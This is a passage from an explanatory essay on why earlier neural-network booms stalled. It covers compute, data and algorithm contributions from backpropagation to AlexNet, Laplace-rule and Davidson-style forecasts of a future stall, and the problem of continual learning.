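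Both improvements also used computing power that nobody had in 1989. The modern techniques almost quadrupled the training time, to what would have been nearly twelve days on the Sun workstation. Training on the larger set took 100 passes instead of 23, so the network was shown an example 5 million times instead of about 168,000. At the 1989 speed, a single run would have taken roughly three months. Karpathy concluded that a time traveller to 1989 would soon have needed a bigger computer.

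### An old algorithm on a graphics card

Cireşan and colleagues ran nearly the opposite experiment. They trained big networks with old, plain backpropagation, using no convolution and not even momentum. Deep networks trained this way had a bad reputation because of the vanishing gradient, and they asked whether backpropagation really failed in such networks or just needed more time. They noted that a test on ordinary processors could take weeks or months, so they used a single GPU to train five fully connected networks on MNIST.

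| Hidden layers | Weights (millions) | Training time (hours) | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.34 | 23.4 | 0.49% |
| 3 | 3.26 | 44.2 | 0.46% |
| 4 | 6.69 | 66.7 | 0.41% |
| 5 | 12.11 | 114.5 | 0.35% |
| 9 | 8.86 | 107.7 | 0.44% |

The best network got 35 of the 10,000 test digits wrong. The previous records were 39 and 40 errors, both from more complicated methods. That lead is too small to show which method is better, but it was remarkable that a plain network could compete at all. Training it on a processor 40 times slower would have taken about half a year.

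Faster hardware explains only part of the improvement, because Cireşan and colleagues also warped, rotated and stretched every training image afresh before each pass. The network rarely received the same image twice, so its 12 million weights could be trained on 60,000 digits without overfitting. A comparison with the networks of the 1990s therefore reflects changes in both data and computing power. The first four networks in the table allow a cleaner comparison, since they all trained on images deformed in the same way. Among these, about five times as much training time and nine times as many weights reduced the number of mistakes from 49 to 35.

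Simard and colleagues had used similar warped images in 2003, and their results give some indication of how much the algorithm contributed. With the same 800 hidden units and the same kind of warping, changing the measure of error from squared error to cross-entropy cut mistakes from 0.9% to 0.7%. They also suspected that some of the field's specialised tricks had only compensated for slow computers. Their machines were about 30 times faster than those of eight years earlier, so they ran hundreds of passes through the training data and left out most of the tricks.

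### Layer-by-layer pretraining

Deep networks had started to work again before they had much hardware behind them. In 2006 Hinton, Osindero and Teh trained a network one layer at a time, without labels. The first layer computes hidden signals hⱼ from an image x, then tries to reconstruct the image from those signals, and computes new hidden signals hⱼ′ from the reconstruction x′. Each weight changes by

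η(xᵢhⱼ − xᵢ′hⱼ′),

which makes the real images more likely under the layer's model and its own reconstructions less likely. When the layer is good at this, its weights stay fixed and its hidden signals become the input on which the next layer trains. In the version that caught on, backpropagation with labelled examples then adjusted all the layers together.

Pretraining got around the vanishing gradient because it gave the weights useful values before any error signal had to pass through several layers. It also used unlabelled images, which are easy to collect. Without any built-in information about which pixels were neighbours, the 2006 network had an error rate of 1.25% on MNIST, compared with 1.4% for the SVM. The margin was small, but it gave researchers a reason to try deep networks again.

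Within about six years most people working on image recognition had stopped using pretraining. Cireşan and colleagues had matched its results with plain backpropagation and observed that pretraining seemed promising mainly for small training sets. In 2011 Xavier Glorot, Antoine Bordes and Yoshua Bengio found that networks of rectified units reached their best results without pretraining when they had plenty of labelled data. Pretraining had largely made up for a shortage of labels and bad starting weights, and by then researchers could fix both directly.

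### Starting weights and rectified units

Glorot and Bengio had worked out in 2010 what good starting weights look like. Suppose a unit receives n signals, each with variance v, through random weights with variance s². Its sum then has variance ns²v. Signals keep their size from layer to layer only if ns² = 1. The error signal travels the other way and obeys the same condition with the number of outgoing connections, m, in place of n. Glorot and Bengio compromised by setting

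s² = 2/(n + m).

A common rule at the time was to draw each weight uniformly from the range between −1/√n and 1/√n, which gives s² = 1/(3n). Each layer then cuts the variance to a third. After ten layers of equal width, both signals and errors shrink to 1/243 of their original size, even if every unit's curve has a slope of 1. Hinton's remark about starting weights was correct, and fixing the problem takes one line of code.

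The same calculation applies to the experiment by Cireşan and colleagues. They drew their starting weights from between −0.05 and 0.05, which gives a variance of about 0.00083, and used a stretched curve with a slope of 1.14 at its centre. With 1,000 units per layer, each layer multiplies the variance by 1,000 × 0.00083 × 1.14², or about 1.09. The variance therefore stayed nearly constant from layer to layer at the start of training, as Glorot and Bengio recommended. Backpropagation was an old algorithm, but someone who set the same nine-layer network's starting weights by the common rule might have seen it fail and blamed the algorithm.

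Rectified units are another way to reduce the vanishing-gradient problem. The slope of such a unit is 1 whenever its sum is positive, so the slopes of active units don't shrink the error signal, however many it passes back through. Kunihiko Fukushima had used the same function in a vision network in 1969, before backpropagation was used to train neural networks.

### What AlexNet combined

ImageNet, the image collection used to train AlexNet, shows how hard it was to get labelled data. Fei-Fei Li had assembled an earlier collection, Caltech-101, herself over a few months by checking the results of image searches. ImageNet was meant to cover some 22,000 kinds of object, which would have taken more than 18 years with student helpers, according to Understanding AI. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, cut that to two years, and Li could pay three people to look at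 each of 14 million pictures. A similar project in 1995 would have had neither image search nor Mechanical Turk. Li also met scepticism. A mentor told her that she had taken the idea "way too far", and she recalled that people "did not believe in data".

Li's team released ImageNet in 2009 and ran a contest with 1,000 of its categories. Entries using SVMs won in 2010 and 2011, and the 2011 winner barely improved on the 2010 one. These two years serve as a rough control. Entrants had the data and modern computers but used methods other than neural networks, and progress was slow.

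In 2012 a convolutional network won the ImageNet competition by a wide margin. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described the network, which had five convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones, with 60 million weights in all. It had a thousand times as many weights as LeCun's 1998 digit reader, but its design was otherwise much the same. Two GPUs trained it in five to six days. In a test on smaller pictures, rectified units had reached a given training error six times faster than hyperbolic tangent units. Dropout reduced overfitting in the fully connected layers but about doubled the number of training steps.

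Each of the four ingredients either saved computing power or made use of it. Without rectified units, training might have taken a month instead of a week, which would have been slow but feasible. Without dropout, the network would have overfitted, and a smaller one would probably have done somewhat worse. But AlexNet would have failed without the GPUs or the data. Its training took about 7 million times as many multiplications as that of LeCun's 1989 network, and would have lasted about 58,000 years at the pace of the Sun workstation LeCun's group used. Hinton's "thousands" is therefore far too low if measured from 1989 rather than the late 1990s.

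### A lucky chip

GPUs were designed for graphics, and Nvidia didn't have neural networks in mind when it opened its chips to general programming in 2006. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that such accidents often decide which research ideas win. An idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available machines and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals. Her main example is what she calls the lost decades of neural networks. Backpropagation and convolution were in place by 1989, but general-purpose processors handled them badly because these processors fetch numbers from memory through a single narrow channel, and a neural network needs all its weights for every example.

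Engineers did try to build better machines in the 1980s and 1990s. One circuit board designed for LeNet could read 1,000 characters a second. But Hooker explains that most parallel computers that reached users favoured the languages of symbolic AI, and that chips made for neural networks were too expensive to keep improving without a consumer market. Gamers later paid for the development of GPUs, which also suited the arithmetic of neural networks. This greatly helped people without large budgets. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another group did the same job with two processor cores and four GPUs.

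Hooker is right that the GPU brought deep learning to university laboratories, but in writing of "lost decades" she attributes too much of the delay to the wrong kind of chip. Cireşan and colleagues estimated that computing power per euro had been growing by a factor of 100 to 1,000 each decade. At that rate, ordinary progress would produce a 40-fold gain in five to eight years. Processor speeds were growing more slowly by 2010, so the wait might have been longer, but most of the delay between 1989 and 2012 occurred because computers of every kind were too slow. LeCun and Bottou had also written a neural-network simulator with Lisp commands by 1988, and the 1989 digit reader ran on it, which weakens Hooker's argument that Lisp is cumbersome for neural networks.

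### Measuring the share of algorithms

Researchers have since tried to measure what algorithms contribute, mostly with language models. They usually measure how much computation a new method saves. If an old method needs C training operations to reach some level of performance and a new one needs C/f, the gain is f. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found in 2020 that the computation needed to match AlexNet had fallen by a factor of 44 in seven years. For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated a gain of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

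In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions behind that second figure. They trained small language models, changing one component at a time, and measured how much computation each version needed to reach the same error. Most changes reduced the computation by less than a factor of two. All the changes together reduced it by a factor of 7.9, far less than the 21.7 that comes from multiplying the separate gains, so the improvements partly overlapped.

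The missing progress turned out to depend on size. Gundlach and colleagues compared the LSTM with its successor, the Transformer, a 2017 design in which every word of a passage can draw directly on the words before it. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less computation to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a more demanding one. Extrapolating this trend to 2023 training budgets gives a factor of 352. Better advice on how to divide computation between a larger network and more text contributes a further factor of 3.7, and all the other changes contribute 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a total gain of about 3,360, of which the Transformer and the better division of computation account for 88% on a logarithmic scale. The factor of 352 is shaky, because the largest network in these experiments had 29 million weights and the 2023 budget is about five orders of magnitude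 larger than those of the LSTM runs, but the finding that the gap widens with size is much better established.

This helps explain the second stall, because an idea whose advantage grows with computing power looks mediocre on small machines, as most neural networks did around 1990. Gundlach and colleagues warn of the same problem today, since a limit on computing power also makes it harder to discover which ideas are good. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a simple model in which a better algorithm helps only as long as there is enough computing power to exploit it.

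Other attempts to divide the credit disagree, largely because they measure different things:

- *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes progress among the most capable models mainly to a nearly 5,000-fold increase in computation, with a factor of 7.5 from algorithms that all developers share. For modest levels of capability, though, the computation needed fell by up to 8,000 times.
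- Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, retrained small language models with the published methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better text saved a factor of 12.0 and better methods 3.7. They add that the main value of the methods may have been to make very large training runs possible at all, which a test on small models can't capture.
- *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) looks at a copy of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 that cost $73 to train, where the original had cost about $43,000. The post splits the factor of 600 into 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for learning algorithms, 2.5 for engineering and 8 for data, but these are openly guesses.

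In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho guesses that better algorithms and data together cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of 10 each year, with a range of 2 to 50. He concedes that much of what his field has called algorithmic progress may be better data. This uncertainty is too wide for anyone to say what percentage of the success since 2012 came from algorithms. Karpathy's small experiment suggests that a single percentage may not exist, because the factors multiply one another's effects.

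### What the second boom lacked

It is still possible to say which shortages could have stopped the second boom on their own. A laboratory's computer in 1998 would have needed between 26 and 160 years for AlexNet's week of training. If the laboratory had had all the algorithms of 2019, the 44-fold saving that Hernandez and Brown measured would have cut this to between seven months and four years, and a few dozen computers working together could have shortened it to weeks. So better algorithms could have replaced much of the missing computing power by the late 1990s. In 1989, the same laboratory would have faced more than a thousand years of training.

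For object recognition, the lack of computing power was the bigger obstacle at the start of the 1990s. By the end of the decade it was the lack of data, because no algorithm could have supplied a million labelled photographs. The thought experiment also overstates the importance of algorithms, because people found the methods of 2019 by running thousands of experiments on fast computers with ImageNet. Someone in 1990 could easily have worked out only the simplest of these methods by hand, such as rectified units and better starting weights.

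Hinton's diagnosis is mostly right for vision, but it explains less convincingly why people left. Few of them had calculated that their computers were a thousand times too slow. Many believed that larger networks would overfit or get stuck, and this belief discouraged the experiments that could have corrected it. In 2010, Cireşan and colleagues were puzzled that they could find no published attempt to train really big plain networks on MNIST.

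### Backpropagation in the 1960s

The first boom stalled instead because nobody then had a working method for training hidden layers. If Widrow or Rosenblatt had found backpropagation in 1960, how far would it have taken them?

A contributor to an online forum estimated that training TD-Gammon took 2 × 10¹³ operations. The figure is reasonable, since it falls between rough totals for two versions of the program. The version with 40 hidden units had 198 inputs and so about 8,000 weights. In 200,000 games of 55 moves, with about 20 legal moves to compare each time, the network evaluates 220 million positions. At two operations per weight, that makes 3.5 × 10¹² operations, not counting the learning itself. The strongest version in Tesauro's 1995 article had twice as many hidden units and played 1.5 million games, which raises the total about fifteenfold, to roughly 5 × 10¹³.

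The prices beside it are badly wrong. The contributor assumed that in 1970 one dollar bought a million operations per second, so that $10,000 worth of hardware could train TD-Gammon in about a day. Hardware that fast would have taken only half an hour, so the calculation is inconsistent. The CDC 6600, the fastest computer of the mid-1960s, cost several million dollars and managed at most about three million operations per second. A million operations per second therefore cost around a million dollars, about a million times the assumed price.

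The table shows how long several later successes would have taken to train at two more realistic speeds. The slower speed, 10,000 operations per second, is roughly that of the IBM 704, which ran Rosenblatt's program in 1958. The faster, a million operations per second, is a fair working speed for the best machines of the later 1960s. The operation counts are estimates based on each network's size and the length of its training.

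| Network | Operations | At 10,000 per second | At 1 million per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family trees, 1986 | 5 × 10⁸ | 14 hours | 8 minutes |
| NETtalk on a child's speech, 1987 | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 5 weeks | 8 hours |
| LeCun's digit reader, 1989 | 6 × 10¹⁰ | 10 weeks | 17 hours |
| TD-Gammon | 2 × 10¹³ | 63 years | 230 days |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 1.6 million years | 16,000 years |

The family-tree demonstration was possible even in 1958. By the late 1960s a team with good access to a top computer could have trained NETtalk overnight. The data could also have been obtained, because a few typists could have transcribed a thousand words, and a magnetic tape could hold several thousand small images of digits. But TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, would have occupied one of the most expensive computers in the world for most of a year. It also needed a second invention, the method of learning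 from successive estimates, although Arthur Samuel's draughts program at IBM had used a similar idea in the 1950s.

The forum contributor also suggested special hardware. SRI stored its weights in magnetic cores, which could switch about 10,000 times per second. Ten thousand cores working at once would perform 10⁸ operations per second, enough to train TD-Gammon in two or three days. But this counts each flip of a core as a finished calculation. Backpropagation has to multiply signals by slopes and then change each weight by a small, accurate amount, and nobody had circuits that could do this cheaply for thousands of weights. Another participant, a computer engineer, objected that circuitry was then so expensive that computers made sense only if a small amount of it did everything in turn. A parallel network needs a large amount of circuitry working at once.

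Access to computers would also have been a problem. Rosenblatt's typical grants of $40,000 to $50,000 would not have bought much time on a machine worth millions, and the laboratories with the best access in the 1960s belonged to symbolic AI researchers. Research also takes many runs, most of which fail. Even with much better computers, Hinton's group abandoned backpropagation for four years after one disappointing trial.

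A missing algorithm therefore explains why the first boom ended when it did. With backpropagation, researchers could probably have built networks that detected symmetry and produced speech twenty years earlier, and Minsky and Papert's book would have needed a different argument. But the next steps required thousands of times more computing power and data than the field had, or more, and no algorithm known even now would have closed that gap. A boom built on backpropagation in 1965 would most likely have stalled by the early 1970s, for the same reasons the 1986 boom stalled in the 1990s.

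## What two false starts are worth as evidence in forecasting

A sceptic can conclude from this history that the present boom in neural networks will probably stall, since both earlier ones did. An enthusiast can conclude from the same events that the method was right all along but came too early, so today's critics should wait, as the earlier critics should have.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, makes a careful version of the sceptical case in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She reviewed the alternating "springs" and "winters" of AI since the 1950s and concluded that the cycle was likely to continue. Muehlhauser examined a related view for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), that people should discount today's forecasts because AI has been overhyped so often. Both arguments depend on how one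 counts a very small number of cases.

### Two stalls in two booms

Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate a chance from a short record. If something happened in s out of n cases, the estimate for the next case is

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

The extra numbers add two imaginary cases, one in which the event happened and one in which it didn't, so that a short record can't produce certainty. With two stalls in two booms, the rule gives a 3/4 probability of another stall. A forecaster in 1988, who knew of only one stall, would have got 2/3.

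The figure of 3/4 has no date attached, so it covers a stall next year and a stall in 2090 equally. A worse defect is that we can count a third boom only if the first two ended. If the 1986 boom had continued, nobody would speak of a separate boom in 2012. A boom can end without stalling, when the method settles into steady use, as Widrow's adaptive filters did. But "every earlier boom stalled" is still close to being true by definition, and the useful information is how long each boom lasted.

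### Counting years

Take the first boom as 1958–66, the second as 1986–95 and the present one as 2012–26. Together they lasted 8 + 9 + 14 = 31 years and produced two stalls, or about 6.5% a year. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of a stall within the next ten years is

1 − (1 − 2/31)¹⁰ ≈ 49%.

Two stalls in 31 years give only a rough estimate of the annual rate. If the true rate were 1.2% a year, the chance of seeing two or more stalls in that time would be one in twenty. If it were 19%, two or fewer would be equally unlikely. Any rate in between fits the record reasonably well, so the chance of a stall within ten years could be anywhere from 11% to 88%.

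The answer also depends on the dates and on what counts as a case.

| How the record is counted | Stalls | Boom-years | Chance per year | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958–66, 1986–95, 2012–26 | 2 | 31 | 6.5% | 49% |
| Longer booms: 1958–69, 1986–2000, 2006–26 | 2 | 45 | 4.4% | 37% |
| Perceptrons left out: 1986–95, 2012–26 | 1 | 23 | 4.3% | 36% |
| AI as a whole: 1956–74, 1980–87, 2000–26 | 2 | 51 | 3.9% | 33% |
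| The slump around 2000 not counted as a stall: 1958–66, 1986–2026 | 1 | 48 | 2.1% | 19% |
| Neural networks plus expert systems (1980–87) and SVMs (1995–2012) | 4 | 55 | 7.3% | 53% |

None of these choices is unreasonable. When the booms are taken to be longer, the first ends with the publication of *Perceptrons*, the second ends with the low standing of neural networks at NIPS in 2000, and the last starts with Hinton's deep network of 2006. The estimate of 19% comes from treating the second slump as a change of fashion. The main neural-network conference didn't shrink during that slump, so a forecaster concerned with the field's survival could reasonably say that the boom of 1986 never ended.

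The dates for AI as a whole come from *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2018), which adds that the third spring seems "here to stay". Other historians date the booms differently. Muehlhauser found that a leading textbook places the field's early disappointments between 1966 and 1973, while Nils Nilsson, who had worked on Minos, called roughly 1975–85 the "boomtimes". Half of Nilsson's boom falls in what others call the first AI winter. Counting booms across all of AI is in any case a poor guide to neural networks, because it mixes them with symbolic AI.

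### A constant risk

The calculation in boom-years treats the yearly risk of a boom ending as constant. However small that risk is, every boom then ends eventually, so using the calculation means accepting the sceptic's conclusion in advance and leaving only the date open.

The record is too short to test the assumption. If booms had a 6.5% chance of ending each year, about 39% would last 14 years or longer, so the length of the present one is unsurprising. That length does contradict the rule of thumb that booms end after eight or nine years, which is all the two earlier cases would have suggested in 2012.

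The risk of a stall could fall as a boom ages, because a method that earns money gives companies a reason to keep paying for research. It could also rise, if each advance needs much more computing power and data than the last. These possibilities lead to very different forecasts, and two completed booms are too little evidence to choose between them.

### When to start the clock

The best-developed treatment of this kind of problem is Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), which forecasts a different event, the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Davidson defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. He set aside all evidence about how close researchers were and used little more than the length of the effort so far. In his model, which Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-informative priors* explains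 in plain terms, each year is a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success.

Under Laplace's rule, if an event has failed to happen in n years, the chance that it happens within the next m years is

m / (n + m + 1).

Davidson counted 64 years without AGI from the field's founding in 1956 to 2020. Given that count, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of AGI by 2036 at 16/81, or 20%. But the same rule would have given researchers in 1956 a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance in their first ten. The ten-year figure becomes 83% if each trial lasts two years instead of one, and 99% if each lasts a month. Davidson argued that a method that would have been so wrong at the start is still too optimistic later.

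He therefore replaced Laplace's starting point of one half with an estimate from comparable efforts, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He preferred a first-year chance of about 1 in 300. After combining several versions of the model, he put the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 8%, with plausible assumptions giving anything from 1% to 18%.

The clock should start, on Davidson's account, at a time before which failure says very little about the chance of success afterwards. He tried several dates. With a first-year chance of 1 in 100, the chance of AGI by 2036 came out as follows:

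- 12% with a start in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable
- 8.9% with a start in 1956
- 3.3% with a start in 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent thought in symbols
- 0.22% with a start in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have always tried to automate work.

In the last figure, a year in the Bronze Age has the same weight as a year of modern research. When Davidson gave years of slow change less weight, the figure rose to between 4% and 5%.

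Neural networks raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. In the table, a year in which a few groups adjusted room-sized machines counts as much as a year of present research. Counting researcher-years instead of calendar years still doesn't support the assumption of a constant risk. Both earlier booms involved few people by today's standards, so nearly all the researcher-years belong to the present boom, which has had no stall. If each researcher-year carried the same risk, both stalls would be very unlikely to come so early.

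Davidson's method can also show how much the two false starts raise the estimated chance of a stall. Suppose the record starts in 2012 and so covers 14 years without a stall. Laplace's rule then gives 10/25, or 40%, for a stall in the next ten years. Adding the earlier booms, with their 17 years and two stalls, raises the estimate to 57%. This is higher than 49% because the rule adds an imaginary stall to the real ones. Under the more cautious starting assumption that a new boom has an even chance of lasting 19 years, adding the earlier booms raises the estimate from 23% to 43%.

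In both versions the false starts are worth just under 20 percentage points. That is substantial, but the full amount applies only if the booms of 1958 and 1986 had the same yearly risk as the present one. A forecaster who thinks that the missing algorithm of the 1960s and the slow computers of the 1990s no longer matter should count only the years since 2012 and add nothing for the earlier booms.

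Davidson admitted that a constant chance per trial was unrealistic. He also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and their results were within a factor of two of his after a few decades. A commenter on the forum version of Epoch AI's explanation, *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, called the method useless because no particular attempt is clearly the "first trial". The objection is fair for the absolute numbers, which depend heavily on the starting point. It matters less for the comparison between estimates with and without the early booms, since both use the same starting point.

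### Methods that never came back

People still tell the story of the perceptron because its descendants succeeded. If deep learning had failed, Rosenblatt would be a minor figure in the history of cybernetics, and nobody would call 1958 a false start. This selection by hindsight greatly weakens the enthusiast's lesson that stalled ideas recover, because the ones that recovered are the ones we remember. It hardly affects the sceptic's lesson that booms can stall.

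The enthusiast needs to know how often a stalled method returns. Neural networks stalled twice and returned both times, so Laplace's rule gives a 3/4 chance that they would return after another stall. But the count should include other methods too, such as expert systems. Figures that Muehlhauser quotes show the AI industry growing from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, a much bigger commercial boom than neural networks had in the same decade. Japan's Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan announced in 1981 to build intelligent computers, was part of the same wave. Mitchell explains that expert systems failed in unfamiliar situations because the experts who supplied the rules relied on common sense that they never wrote down. The Fifth Generation met similar problems, and neither it nor expert systems came back. SVMs, which led the field around 2000, lost their lead in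 2012 and haven't regained it.

If we include expert systems and SVMs, two of the four stalled methods came back, and the estimate drops from 3/4 to 1/2. If we also define "method" narrowly, the single-layer perceptron never returned, since the networks that succeeded had trained hidden layers. Only one of the four then came back, and the estimate drops to 1/3. Even this is probably too high, because histories leave out most forgotten methods.

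Davidson's list of eleven successful research efforts has the same bias. Their median completion time was 75 years, but the list leaves out failures, so it can't show how often such efforts fail. To allow for this, he made a conservative estimate of a 25% chance of success within 100 years, alongside an optimistic one of 50% within 50 years.

By contrast, including the methods that died raises the ten-year risk of a stall only from 49% to 53%. The sceptic has a different selection problem, because a method that grows steadily is seldom called a boom. Machine learning as a whole rose quickly in the 1990s, by Mitchell's account, and has kept growing. If a forecaster takes 1990 as its start, the field has gone 36 years without a stall, and Laplace's rule gives a 10/47, or 21%, risk of one in the next ten.

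A stall is evidence against a method, though weaker evidence than the critics of 1969 supposed. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of dead ends stall and that 60% of sound methods do too. Someone who thought a method equally likely to be sound or a dead end should, after seeing it stall, lower the chance that it is sound from 50% to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.95), or 39%. That would be a reason to move some money to other methods, but not to abandon this one.

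Waiting would also have been poor advice for an individual researcher. Someone who stayed with neural networks in 1966 waited 20 years for backpropagation and 46 for AlexNet. Widrow left the field, and he made better use of those years working on adaptive filters than he would have by building larger perceptrons.

### Forecasts made at the time

Forecasts made at the time partly correct for hindsight, because the forecasters didn't know which approaches would succeed. In one of the best, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that brain-like networks had a long-range future, but that he didn't expect spectacular results "within the next decade or two" without a breakthrough in neurophysiology. The next boom began 23 years later, and came from a breakthrough in mathematics rather than neurophysiology.

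Muehlhauser presents Shannon as an early expert whose expectations look reasonable in hindsight. But Mitchell quotes Shannon saying in 1961 that he confidently expected something not far from the robots of science fiction within 10 or 15 years. Apparently a forecaster can judge one method correctly and still be wrong about the whole field.

Poggio gave no end date for his warning that neural networks might go the way of perceptrons, so whether he was right depends on when one checks. He also said that neural networks had not solved the big problems of vision or speech, which remained true for years. Daniel Hillis, who designed a well-known parallel computer, was sceptical for another reason. Olazaran quotes him as saying in 1989 that it was a seductive idea that intelligence might emerge from a large enough network without anyone first understanding it. Hillis objected that this gave engineers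 no guidance on what to build. Connecting units was indeed not enough, but his doubt looks weaker now, because engineers later gained a great deal by training larger networks whose workings they didn't understand.

Olazaran forecast that neither side would lose outright this time. Poggio's forecast pointed the opposite way, yet both were arguably right about the 1990s. Neural networks lost prestige, as Poggio might have predicted, but kept their journals, meetings and customers, as Olazaran's forecast implied. Neither man had defined failure, so both forecasts could be counted as correct. The 1995 bets, which had dates, are far easier to score.

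John Pierce, the research director of Bell Laboratories, raised the problem of predictions without deadlines at a panel discussion in 1961. When Minsky offered to bet that an IBM 704, the type of computer used in Rosenblatt's demonstration, could eventually read printed letters faster than a person, Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

The well-known failed predictions also give a misleading picture of what experts believed. A 1972 survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists when machines would reach adult human intelligence. Only 27% said within 20 years, which proved wrong, while 42% said more than 50. Researchers who expected slow progress had little reason to publish a date. Of 65 published forecasts that Muehlhauser examined, 46 came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a circle of 1990s futurists, and people who answered one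 interviewer's questions in 2011–12.

Muehlhauser also found that predictions of human-level AI were concentrated in 1956–73, whereas the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about useful expert systems. The collection has only three predictions of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, and all three extrapolated the growth of computing power. So experts made one early wave of failed predictions of human-level AI, rather than a new one in every boom. This weakens the argument that nobody should believe them now because "they always say this".

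He guesses that with fewer than 15 hours of study in the 1960s he might have shared the optimism of Simon and Minsky, but that with more than 40 hours he would have been closer to the views of Shannon and Pierce, though he concedes that he can't know. If he is right, knowing the field's actual problems protected people better against hype than a record of past disappointments, which hardly existed in the 1960s.

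### Looking for a common cause

Mitchell's argument is more than a count of winters. She thinks that people keep making overconfident predictions because they misunderstand intelligence, and she describes four fallacies:

- treating success on a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence
- assuming that what is easy for people is easy for machines
- giving programs and tests names such as "understanding" or "reading", which make them sound more capable than they are
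- supposing that intelligence is all in the brain and needs no body.

If these errors persist, promises will go on failing, but whether failed promises cause a stall is a separate question. A prominent warning from 1984 supports the connection. The AI researcher Drew McDermott described how funding might collapse within five years if autonomous vehicles failed to appear, and an AI winter arrived at about that time. Mitchell's paper opens with similar promises, of self-driving cars by 2020. Those failed too, yet money and researchers kept flowing into neural networks. McDermott's mechanism also fits the earlier neural-network stalls poorly, since a technical dead end in the first and a convenient rival in the second drove many researchers away.

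Some of Mitchell's examples soon became dated. She listed conversational companions among the technologies that had proved much harder than expected, and within two years chatbots were an everyday product. She also cited, as a sign of renewed optimism, a 2008 prediction by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s. People still argue over what would count as human level, but the prediction looks far better now than it did in 2021. Her forecast that the cycle would continue had no deadline and could still come true. Five years without a stall is only weak evidence against it, because even if the risk of a stall were 6.5% a year, there would be a 72% chance of going five years without one.

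Bottou looked in *Perceptrons* for a common cause of the declines. He had first read the book in the late 1980s, as the work that had supposedly ended perceptron research. After neural networks had declined and returned once more, he reread it to find out what Minsky and Papert had understood about these declines. He thought this question more interesting than whether the book had killed the field.

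This approach makes better use of two cases than counting does. If both booms stalled for the same reason and that reason still applies, a third stall is more likely than any of the rates above suggest, but if it no longer applies, the two stalls are nearly irrelevant. Part of Bottou's talk *Perceptrons Revisited* (2015) offers a candidate reason, the lack of an ability to build on the work of others. A programmer can reuse an existing program as a component, but the networks of the first two booms mostly started from nothing for each new task. Bottou's outline of the talk now describes this part as anticipating foundation models, which are large networks that engineers train once and then adapt to many uses. If the earlier networks stalled because they lacked this ability, the present boom has at least some of what they were missing.

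## Whether the causes of the earlier stalls could return

Five causes besides the lack of reusable networks contributed to the stalls of the 1960s and 1990s. Some have disappeared, and others have returned in a different form.

| Cause | First boom | Second boom | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known obstacle with no remedy | Training hidden layers | Training many layers | Learning after release, with partial workarounds |
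| Too little computing power or data | Not yet the main limit | Severe | Supply growing fast, at a rate that can't last |
| Better rival | Symbolic AI, in funders' eyes | The SVM | None outside neural networks |
| Funder who withdraws | The Navy and ARPA | DARPA, in part | Nervous investors, rising budgets |
| Weak theory | No guarantee of speed | No convincing guarantee for new examples | Still weak |

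### Learning after release

In 1965, researchers working on layered networks knew they needed a way to train hidden units, but nobody had one. The closest equivalent today is the problem of continual learning, which means continuing to learn from experience. The weights of a large language model, a network trained to predict text, normally stop changing when a company releases it. The model can use what it reads during a task and keep notes for later ones, but its weights stay the same even after a year of office work.

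Engineers could keep running backpropagation on each day's work, but this tends to damage the network. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described one kind of damage in 1989. They taught a small network to add 1 to other numbers and then to add 2, and learning the new sums wiped out the old ones. Both sets of sums used the same weights, and backpropagation calculated the slopes only from the current examples, so nothing protected the earlier learning. In the single training step on XOR, correcting the answer for (1,1) made the answer for (1,0) worse for the same reason.

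Networks can also become worse at learning new tasks. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues at the University of Alberta trained networks on a long series of tasks, each of which was to distinguish two kinds of ImageNet picture. Accuracy on new tasks fell from about 89% early in the series to about 77% by the 2,000th, roughly what a network without hidden layers achieves. Repeatedly resetting a small share of the least useful units to random weights fixed the problem in their experiments, but these networks were far smaller than a modern language model.

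Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), sees a more fundamental problem. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that language models imitate what people write and so have no real goal and no way to find out whether they are right. He expected systems that learn as animals do, by acting, seeing what happens and adjusting, to eventually overtake language models.

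Companies already train language models by reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, and the results go beyond imitation. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which learned this way, solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. OpenAI reported in its announcement of the language model GPT-6 Astra that the model had already helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, which had no published solutions for it to copy.

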